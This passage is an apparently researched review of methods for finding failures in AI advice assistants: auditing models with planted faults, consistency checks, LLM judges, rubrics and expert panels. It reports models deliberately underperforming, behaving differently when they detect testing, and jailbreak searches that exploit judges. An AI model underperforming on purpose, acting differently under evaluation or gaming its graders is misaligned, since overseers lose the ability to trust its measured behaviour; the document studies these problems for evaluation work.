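Shenoy and colleagues also measured false alarms. Their add-on reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that had this fault and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not. One such report therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model has the fault, while a response without one lowers the odds by only about a fifth. More generally, they found that the add-on tends to describe behaviours from its own training examples even when a model has none of them.

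### Planted and natural failures

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that developed gradually during ordinary training. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some tricks, such as starting a confession and letting the model finish it, work only because of how researchers planted the fault. But an ordinary fault in an advice assistant, such as a habit of inventing benefits, could be easier to find than AuditBench's versions because the assistant hasn't been trained to hide it.

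Natural failures may also disappear during tests because, as Kaur noted, models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic used its translation tool on a Claude model solving problems from a popular programming benchmark. For 26% of the problems, the translations indicated that the model was aware of being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

AuditBench also contained a failure that nobody had planted. An error in the training data for some of the original models taught them to continue past the end of their answers and write the user's next message. The researchers discovered this only when they had a language model check 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for unplanned behaviour. The fault was visible in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models trained on the flawed data, but the agent had been looking for something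 else. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

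## Checking answers against each other

Testers of an unaltered assistant don't know what failure to look for, as they would if they had planted one, and they usually can't confirm that its advice is right. But they can ask it related questions and check whether the answers are consistent with each other. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, which the computer scientist Tsong Yueh Chen proposed in 1998. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine it with language models, and finds that such work grew rapidly after 2024.

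### A rule in place of an answer

Suppose a program calculates sines to 100 digits. A tester who doesn't know sin(1.234) to 100 digits can't check the output directly. But sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, so the tester can also run the program on π − 1.234 and compare the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

The rule sin(π − x) = sin(x) is a metamorphic relation. Zheng and colleagues define such a relation as a property that links two or more inputs and their outputs, and that a program must have to be correct. It doesn't have to be an equation. If someone searches a booking site for hotels in Sydney and then adds a price limit, the second list should contain only hotels from the first.

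Correct answers satisfy any valid metamorphic relation, so if a set of answers violates one, at least one answer is wrong, though the violation doesn't show which. Answers that satisfy the relation may all be wrong too, so it is only a partial oracle, which can reject answers but not confirm them. For example, a program that returns 0 for every x passes every test of sin(π − x) = sin(x), and so does one that returns sin²(x). Adding sin(−x) = −sin(x) would expose the second program but not the first, and it would also miss a program that returns 2 sin(x).

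### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this logic to three kinds of judgment that people cannot easily mark as right or wrong. One was Leela Chess Zero's evaluation of chess positions. The program plays far better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A beginner who can't say what the rating should be can still see that some pairs of positions should have the same one. For example, rotating a board that has no pawns should not change the rating, and neither should playing the only legal move.

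| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | Ratings differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large disagreements were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate.

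The positions in the table came from a database of games or from random generation. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the positions that have produced the largest disagreements so far. With Leela at a stronger setting, random sampling of rotated boards found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, and three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. The algorithm found fewer of the smallest differences than random sampling because it selects for large ones.

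The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events years ahead, such as whether women would hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, rewording a question should not change the forecast, and the predicted world record for the 100 metres should never get slower over time. Counting only violations above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 broke the rules about opposites on 10.9% of questions, rewording on 12.5% and trends on 16.0%. It failed on 58.8% of the sets of questions linked by Bayes' rule, which relates conditional probabilities. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on every check.

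The legal tests included bail decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo for 1,560 suspects. The researchers made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and left everything else unchanged. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. At least one decision in each of these pairs is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing who deserves bail.

A smaller model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording one fact at random rarely changed its prediction. When the researchers reworded the fact the model attended to most, half of its predictions of "no violation" flipped. A tester who tried only random rewordings could have reported almost no failures.

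These systems are now outdated, and their violation rates are little guide to those of current ones. The difference between random and targeted tests is more likely to last. Fluri and colleagues expect inconsistencies in stronger models to become so rare that only a guided search can find them.

### Consistency and accuracy

Inconsistency proves an error, but it is less clear whether a more consistent system makes fewer errors overall. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten checks on forecasts. They measured each violation by the profit it would guarantee a gambler. For example, if a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bet that pays $1 if a party loses costs 40 cents at those odds. A gambler who buys one against each party spends 80 cents and gets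 back at least $1, whoever wins.

The researchers compared these scores with accuracy on questions whose outcomes they already knew. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. For some checks the correlation was above 0.9, while others provided little information. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, the forecasts improved only on the checks used for the adjustment, not on other checks or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for the rule about opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for the rule about rewording. Training an assistant to pass a consistency check may therefore make that check useless for judging accuracy.

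*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released models that answer fixed-choice questions about a text, such as which team should handle a customer's request. Its 12,000 tests check 50 relations between answers, most of them laws of probability. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100 for coherence. They did worst on questions paired with their negations, where no model scored above 32.5.

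Feng also scored a reference model that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability. Its coherence score of 89.4 was higher than any real model's, although its accuracy of 39.8% was no better than chance. It always gives "yes" a probability of 50%, so its probabilities of "yes" for a question and its negation always add up to 100%. It fails only some of the relations. For example, it gives each of three options a third, but if a tester merges two of them, it gives the merged option a half instead of two thirds.

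### False alarms in language tasks

For a violation to prove an error, the test itself must also be sound. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. Most require an answer to stay the same after a harmless change, such as a typing error, a synonym or an irrelevant extra sentence. Others require it to change, for example after the tester adds a negation. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two things mentioned in a text. Of about 561,000 tests, 18% reported a violation.

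The researchers had chosen datasets with labelled answers, so they could compare the two methods.

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

Labels detected more faults overall. They marked about 37% of the original answers as wrong, and the relations flagged only about a quarter of those. A model that misunderstands a question often misunderstands the altered version in the same way. If relations caught the same share of an assistant's failures, 3,000 independent tests without a violation would support an upper bound of about 0.4% on its failure rate, compared with 0.1% for perfect graders. The relations did flag some cases that the labels could not, because the labels covered only the original inputs and the model may have been wrong about the altered ones.

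Cho and colleagues then examined 967 violations by hand, taking three from each combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms. The 38% is a share of the reported violations, so it is not the false-alarm rate.

Faulty alterations caused the most false alarms. A program meant to add a small spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could reasonably fail to understand. In other cases the change was too slight to have the intended effect. Synonyms caused false alarms in sentiment ratings, since a film someone calls "superb" may deserve a higher score than one they call "great".

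Comparing the answers caused most of the rest. The researchers used a small language model to measure whether two answers had similar meanings, and it often rated two replies as different when both meant "unknown". Some questions also had several correct answers. If one reply described Charles II as the son of Charles I and another described him as Charles I's successor, the program would report a contradiction. These problems don't arise when testing a squaring function with the relation x² = (−x)², because changing the sign of a number and comparing two numbers are both exact operations.

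Repeating the tests does not remove these false alarms, because the question is still badly altered each time it is asked. Cho and colleagues ran the violating tests nine more times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty alterations. Testers who kept only the most repeatable violations would therefore keep a larger share of these false alarms than of the real faults.

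### Relations for the job question

If the person deciding whether to leave work to care for their mother asked the same question under a different name, the advice should not change. Testing this relation takes more than one reply per name. If an assistant recommends resigning in 30% of its replies whatever the name, two replies will disagree 42% of the time by chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The tester has to compare how often the assistant recommends resigning under each name. With 400 replies per name, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about six percentage points.

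Suppose the assistant recommends resigning to 30% of users called Emma and 50% of users called Fatima. Unlike the sine program's outputs, these replies may all be acceptable, but the gap is evidence that the assistant treats people unequally, which may be a serious failure. The gap could also have a legitimate cause, because a name can suggest where a user lives and the law differs between countries. The tester can rule this out by stating the country in both versions.

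Another relation is that larger savings should not make leaving look riskier. Like the bail test, this checks only the direction of a change, so nobody has to decide how risky leaving is. An assistant that calls resignation manageable for someone with no savings and reckless for someone with a year's income in the bank is wrong in at least one of those answers. The relation can fail where the state stops supporting carers whose savings exceed a limit, because a person just above the limit may run out of money sooner than one just below it. The tester could avoid this problem by comparing only very different amounts, such as one month's expenses and three years'. A person or judge would still have to decide which of two long replies makes leaving sound riskier.

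Now suppose the user adds that the mother already has a paid carer. One adviser might say that the main reason for resigning has gone. Another might say that the user wanted time with their mother, which a paid carer does not provide. If the tester requires the advice to stay the same, an assistant that sensibly takes the carer into account may fail, and if the tester requires it to change, so may one that sensibly gives priority to the time the user has left with their mother. Each version of the relation assumes that one side of this disagreement is right, so a violation would not prove that the assistant was wrong.

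Relations are more reliable for the parts of a reply that have one correct answer. If the country and the job stay the same, rewording the question should not change whether the user has a legal right to paid leave. If the assistant asserts the right in one reply and denies it in another, at least one reply is false. A tester who knows no employment law can find this contradiction and then pay a lawyer to settle it.

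### Relations that someone can prove

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) deals with optimisation models, where the relations that should hold between answers can be proved mathematically. An optimisation model describes a decision in equations, such as how many vans and trucks to send to make deliveries at the lowest cost, and a program called a solver finds the best plan. Language models can write these equations from an ordinary description of the problem, but the solver may run without error on equations that describe a different problem.

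Li and Hai derive their tests from the role each number plays in the description. If a number is a capacity, raising it cannot make the best plan worse, because every plan that was possible before is still possible. If every activity costs money and nothing has to be delivered, the cheapest plan must cost zero. These tests raise no false alarms as long as the roles are identified correctly. In the experiments, they flagged none of the models known to be correct, while an earlier method flagged 54.9% of them. The earlier method treats a model as faulty if an extreme change to a capacity barely affects the result, but a correct model need not react to a change in a capacity that the best plan doesn't use up.

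The tests caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error that the researchers introduced. The researchers could also derive which errors the tests would miss. No test detects when all the costs have been multiplied by the same factor, but this error is harmless because the cheapest plan stays the cheapest. The tests also miss an extra restriction that never affects the plan at the values tried. If a single cost is in the wrong unit, no test that changes one number at a time will detect it, but swapping all the data for two interchangeable activities can. Li and Hai never treat a model that passes as certified correct.

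Their guarantee depends on reading the description correctly. When no human has annotated the roles, a language model has to extract them, and it makes mistakes. The researchers examined 155 flags on models that had produced the right optimal value. Only 23.2% came from genuine defects in a model's structure, and most of the others came from errors in extracting the roles. So even though the mathematics is exact, false alarms return when someone has to interpret ordinary language. Someone testing advice has the same problem of interpretation, and also has no theorem for working out how a paid carer should affect a good answer.

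### When a system is consistently wrong

An assistant that tells every carer about the same nonexistent right to paid leave will pass tests that vary names, savings and wording. These tests cannot detect the error, so clean results don't limit how often it could occur. Defenders of consistency checks can reply that such errors may be unusual, and that consistent systems may still be better overall, as Paleka and colleagues found with forecasters.

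Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the opposite in medicine. They asked each of ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a stated property, and then asked it whether its output had that property. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers it. They compared the models' consistency on these tests with how often each model repeated mistakes from a physician-validated catalogue.

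The more self-consistent models were more prone to the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. Their estimate implies that a model scoring 0.2 higher on consistency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, has about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

The study is observational and covers only ten models, so it does not show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. The association also weakened substantially when the researchers left out one test, in which a model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. That test resembles the mistakes, because many of them leave out a safety warning or a follow-up step. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would also score well for consistency, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge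 that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistent understanding.

Their result also concerns models that review their own work, whereas the forecasting checks compare answers to different questions, so both findings can be true. Someone who wants to use consistency as a sign of quality in employment advice would have to show that more consistent advice tends to be better, and that requires a set of cases where someone already knows which answers are good.

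### Stability as a reason to rely on advice

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose using consistency to assess how widely a recommendation holds, without treating every change of answer as a fault. They call the breadth of a recommendation's support "epistemic warrant". Since nobody can observe this directly, they estimate it with four tiers of tests on a choice between two options.

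The first tier repeats the question, and the second rewords it or reverses the order of the options. A recommendation that changes in either tier has no warrant. The third tier covers narrower cases, and a recommendation that changes there has conditional warrant. The fourth covers broader or neighbouring cases. A recommendation that changes only in this tier has basic warrant, and one that never changes has strong warrant.

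Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to leave work to care for their mother, and it recommends staying. If it recommends leaving when the tester swaps only the order of "leave" and "stay", the user has little reason to rely on either answer. If its recommendation changes only when the mother has a paid carer, the user should settle whether she will have one before acting on the answer. The tester can find this dependence without deciding whether a paid carer ought to change the advice.

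The researchers tried the method on 100 everyday questions with seven models. The share of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81% for a small Llama model. The models' stated confidence was a poor substitute for the method. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician should prefer selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, but changed their answers when the researchers repeated or rephrased the question.

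These grades are hard to validate without correct answers. Vardi and Sedoc found that people tended to agree more on questions where a model's recommendation had stronger warrant. The correlation was significant for six of the seven models, where it ranged from 0.37 to 0.59. But people can agree on a bad answer, so this is indirect evidence. Experts also designed or reviewed 40 questions meant to represent the four grades. For 30 of them, the experts named the better option, and every recommendation that received any warrant matched their choice. But the models' grades matched the intended ones for only 30% to 60% of the questions, depending on the model.

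Vardi and Sedoc do not claim that strong warrant makes a recommendation correct. A tester can try only some of the reasonable variations, so the method may miss one that would change the answer. They also warn that a "stubborn" model could receive strong warrant for everything. An assistant that ignores the paid carer would look more dependable than one that takes the carer into account. An assistant could also give the same recommendation in every test based on a right to paid leave that does not exist.

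They therefore treat the grade as one factor in deciding whether to rely on the advice. The same grade might be enough for a choice that is easy to reverse, such as asking an employer about unpaid leave, but not for resigning.

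## Using judges, rubrics and experts to recognise failures

An assistant that gives every carer the same bad advice can pass every consistency check, so somebody also has to assess the advice itself. Suppose the assistant tells the person with a sick mother and no savings to resign at once because carers have a legal right to six months' paid leave, but the person's country has no such right. A tester could give this reply to a judge, mark it against a rubric, or show it to a panel of experts.

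### How each method reaches a verdict

The judge is a language model. The tester gives it the question and the reply and asks whether the advice is acceptable. It returns a verdict in seconds, usually with a reason. The verdict is based on whatever the model learned in training, which may not include this country's employment law.

A rubric replaces the general question with specific yes-or-no questions for a person or a judge to answer, such as whether the reply invents a leave entitlement or ignores the lack of savings. The first of these criteria is based on the law and the second on the user's message. A criterion that the reply should recognise the value of time with the mother is based only on its author's opinion.

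The experts on a panel read the reply, then either vote on it or discuss it until they agree. Their authority comes from their training and the reasons they can give. An employment lawyer would catch the invented right, and a debt adviser would probably ask about the rent. If the experts disagree about how much a grown child owes a parent, a vote determines what the tester records, but it doesn't show who is right.

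Mughal and Bilal distinguish how a verdict is produced from why it should be trusted. Saying that a language model judged an output describes only how the verdict was produced. If the model applies a lawyer's rubric, the reason to trust the verdict is the lawyer's authority, though the model may still misapply the rubric.

OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that a reply's score is its total points divided by the most it could have earned, with negative scores raised to zero. In one of their examples, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling. The reply earns 7 points for mentioning fluids but loses 10 for not telling the clinician to call for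 emergency help. It also misses the 18 points available for saying so early and for giving exact doses. Its total is −3 out of a possible 25, so it scores zero.

A less lopsided total can hide a failure. Suppose a rubric for the job question gives 8 points for explaining how the user could manage without savings, 5 for suggesting unpaid leave and 4 for recognising the value of time with the mother, and takes off 10 for inventing a legal right. A reply that does all four scores 7 out of 17. A reply that ignores the savings but meets the other two criteria and invents no legal right scores 9. Neither score shows what went wrong, so someone searching for failures needs the verdict on each criterion.

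*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to mark 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. These rubrics contained 41,180 criteria, about 30% of which described things to avoid. Most of the criteria (85%) were each written by physicians for a single conversation, and the rest were consensus criteria, which apply to many.

### Why most reports of a rare failure are false

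When failures are rare, even an accurate judge produces mostly false reports. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies contain a real failure. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate reports 90 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 acceptable replies. About 99% of its verdicts are correct, compared with 99.9% for a judge that approved every reply, but just 90 of its 1,089 reports, or about 8%, are right.

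The table keeps the same judge and changes how common failures are.

| Real failures in 100,000 replies | Real failures reported | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

With 100 real failures, raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of correct reports to only 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would increase that share to 47%.

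A tester who wants only the failure rate can try to subtract the false alarms. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the rate that a judge reports on average. If p is the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, it is

s × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives (reported rate − f)/(s − f), which correctly turns the 1.089% in the example into 0.1%. But if the tester thinks the false-alarm rate is 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate falls to 0.04%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 40,000 replies that someone has confirmed are acceptable, and that error is still as large as the failure rate.

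The same formula shows how a judge can make equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. On the first system, the judge has 76% sensitivity and a 16% false-alarm rate, so it reports a failure rate of 46%. On the second, it has 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-alarm rate, so it reports 60%. A tester comparing two advice assistants would therefore need to measure the judge's errors separately on each.

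Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with one method of getting models to comply with harmful requests. With a rule-based judge, the method's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. The figures don't show which judge was more accurate.

A perfectly accurate judge would not help if the test itself misidentified failures. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. It also included ten requests about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

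### Searches that exploit the judge

The arithmetic so far assumes a constant false-alarm rate of 1%, but a search can push it much higher. Suppose the judge wrongly reports replies as failures when they repeat the user's plan to resign before arguing against it. A search program rewarded for each report may learn to write messages that the assistant repeats back. Reported failures will then increase while the advice stays sound. In the example above, false reports outnumber real ones eleven to one before the search begins, so the program is likely to find the judge's mistakes first.

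Sampling many replies has a similar effect, even if the search learns nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison of two attacks, one of which could pick the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the other had only one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Similarly, if a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate checks 392 harmless responses to each request, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one failure for 98% of requests.

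*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether judges remain reliable during such attacks. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both plainly and through four more elaborate attacks. People rated the outputs from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four judges and looked for the effects of three shifts from the conditions in which developers normally validate a judge: attacks can distort a model's writing, models write differently from one another, and some subjects are harder to judge than others, as subtle propaganda is compared with explicit violence.

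In the main comparison, half the outputs were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the four judges were right between 51% and 59% of the time overall. One of the four correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs in response to plain requests, but 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Making a judge stricter or more lenient did not solve the problem, because its scores barely separated harmful outputs from harmless ones.

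These figures come from an unusually difficult set of outputs. To save effort, the researchers labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had classified as harmful. This removed most obvious refusals, which the four judges would probably have classified correctly. It also removed every harmful output that StrongREJECT missed. The study is therefore good evidence that judges raise false alarms during attacks, but weak evidence of how many failures they miss.

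The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in its abstract but 6,442 in its introduction. The abstract's figure matches the sum of the 2,370 labels by the researchers and the 4,272 by a labelling service. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper reports that higher harm ratings were rarer. If so, people found harm in only 22% of the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. That share depends on how the researchers chose outputs to label, so it doesn't show how often StrongREJECT would be right in another search.

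The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of the judge's reports that people confirmed. The correction most changed the result for Best-of-N, an attack that randomly alters the characters of a request and can try up to 10,000 times. In the paper's opening comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because it ignores missed failures and treats a request with ten reported outputs like a request with one. The researchers recommend collecting several reported outputs for each request, so that at least one is more likely to be a real failure.

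Human ratings of harmfulness did not consistently rise as the attacks progressed, even though one attack used a judge's verdicts as its reward. That fits the idea that such searches partly learn to get favourable verdicts from the judge. But the researchers note that labelling only reported outputs may have made the early ones look unusually harmful.

In ordinary software testing, researchers complain more about missed failures than about false alarms. Of the 83 studies of model-based oracles that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 38 report that checks were too weak or missing, and only 11 report that checks were so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. The most common problem, discussed in 60 studies, is a model asserting behaviour that the program doesn't have, and 29 mention that results depend on the wording of the prompt. Mughal and Bilal warn that these counts may not match how often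 the problems occur. Only 13 studies tested whether an oracle caught faults that researchers had introduced, which is a direct measure of its sensitivity.

### How far experts agree

Researchers usually measure a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of experts, but experts often disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed verdicts from 186 of the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench. The physicians decided whether a reply met one of 34 consensus criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which were judged by two physicians. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases.

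A 22.5% rate of disagreement greatly affects what counts as a failure. If exactly two physicians had judged every case, both would have marked the criterion as unmet in about 12% of cases, and at least one would have done so in about 34%. When the criterion describes something a good reply must do, a tester could report either figure as the failure rate, depending on whether one objection is enough to count as a failure.

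The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad replies and split over borderline ones. The method partly produces this pattern, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same verdicts to measure the quality of the replies. The disagreement did not come from a few unusual physicians, since leaving out the seven who differed most from the rest lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

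Physicians disagreed more when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts. They split on 28.0% of those cases, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. This suggests that testers could reduce disagreement about the job question by stating the user's country, income and how long the caring is likely to last. Most of the disagreement would remain, because this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation. Adding these details would also make the test less realistic, since people often leave them out.

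Disagreements about individual criteria carry over into scores. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians marked each reply and agreed on 75.6% of criteria, but the scores calculated from their verdicts on the same reply differed by an average of 0.235, out of a maximum of 1.

HealthBench uses the language model GPT-4.1 as its judge, and GPT-4.1 agrees with the physicians about as well as they agree with one another. It scored 0.709 on a measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, and *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. Both checks covered only the consensus criteria, not the much larger set of criteria that physicians had written for single conversations. A judge that matches a typical physician also still disagrees with many other physicians.

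Experts disagreed more when they rated broader qualities. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. They shared a rubric with eight five-point scales and practised with it together for 90 minutes. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 is poor. Ratings differed most for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least for those about ADHD. Low reliability can also arise when the replies are similar in quality, because raters then have little real difference to detect.

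The scale for boundaries shows a deeper problem, because two psychiatrists applied different standards. One gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of replies a 2. Another thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to offer therapy, and gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. If a score of 2 or less counts as a failure, the first would report at least 92% of the replies as failures and the second none. When the second gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2, and averaging the two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view.

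Leaving out contested cases can also produce labels that experts mostly agree on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers to score proposals for AI safety research, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched those of researchers in another pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the figure was 49% overall but 68% for preferences in which the researcher was strongly confident, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

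For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a clear gap between the two scores, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that experienced researchers would match the labels on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them on 60%, and the other models were not clearly better than chance. Swapping the order of the proposals shifted some models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The test measures whether models can pick the proposal that experts prefer, not whether they can tell that a proposal is bad, so it isn't a direct measure of how well they recognise failures. But it shows that a judge can be poor at reproducing even judgments that experts make with confidence.

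### Checking reported failures by hand

A judge whose failure reports are usually wrong can still help testers find real failures, because people can check each report. In the earlier example, they would have to read 1,089 reported replies instead of all 100,000. At three minutes each, that takes about 54 hours instead of 5,000. If the readers also have 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent of the judge's, they will confirm 81 real failures and about ten false ones. The share of reports that are correct rises from 8% before this check to 89% among those the readers confirm.

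Some confirmed failures need no such calculation. Once an employment lawyer has established that the user's country gives no right to six months' paid leave, it is clear that the assistant made a false statement that someone could have acted on, whatever the judge's track record.

Narrow criteria make such confirmation easier. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria that clinicians helped develop for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. People applying these criteria reached substantial agreement, whereas the psychiatrists using broader scales did not. The comparison is imperfect because these raters were not specialists and none of the messages came from real users.

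Even when people agree on a criterion, a judge may apply it badly. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators used the judge's rubric to check replies against nine requirements. Claude Opus 4.6, as the judge, agreed with them at least 80% of the time on six of the nine, but only 70% of the time on whether a reply's tone was too flattering, where pairs of people agreed 90% of the time. With only 20 examples per requirement, these percentages are uncertain, but two other judges also fell well below the human figure.

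Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time when all the others were wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would not have dropped. In the psychosis study, a single judge did slightly better than a jury of several models.

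Agreement among models can also make their judgements look more reliable than they are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked human experts and AI models to assess comments on scientific papers. Agreement beyond chance on whether a comment was significant was 0.83 to 0.88 between models, 0.43 to 0.55 between models and people, and 0.44 among the human experts. Nobody knows whether the models' shared standard is better or worse than the experts'. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found a similar gap on 90 items, with agreement of 0.60 between two leading models and 0.17 between two people, though one of those people was not an expert. For the job question, a judge with access to the current law and another that checks only the user's finances would be more useful than five judges with similar training.

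Checking reports by hand does not reveal unreported failures. In the example, the judge missed ten failures and the human readers rejected another nine. Testers could look for the ten among the 98,911 replies that the judge accepted, but a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. It takes less work to give the judge replies with known failures and count how many it reports for each kind of failure.

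## Advice systems under benchmarks, failure search and real use

Judges, rubrics and experts can assess a reply once a tester has obtained it. Testers obtain different replies depending on whether they use a fixed benchmark, a search for failures or records of real use, and the results for one system can differ greatly. For example, researchers have given OpenAI's GPT-4o medical exam questions, searched it for failures and studied members of the public consulting it. In April 2025, OpenAI also withdrew an update that made the model flatter its users.

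### Medical exam questions under attack

In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) audited 15 language models, including GPT-4o, and added a sixteenth for the tests described here. The median score was 86% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It fell to 80% when they told the models that more than one option could be correct.

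The researchers kept that instruction and took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. An AI agent then altered each question for up to five rounds. It read the model's earlier answers, chose from six kinds of alteration, and stopped as soon as the model got the question wrong. The median model failed on 94% of these questions. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

| Alteration | What the agent does | Correct answer afterwards | Researchers' rating of plausibility in use |
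|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the correct option with "None of the options are correct" | The replacement | Low |
| Question inversion | Asks which options are not the best | All the other options | Low |
| Choice expansion | Adds similar but wrong options, for eight or nine in total | Unchanged | Low |
| Narrative distraction | Inserts an irrelevant remark, such as a cousin's favourite number | Unchanged | Medium |
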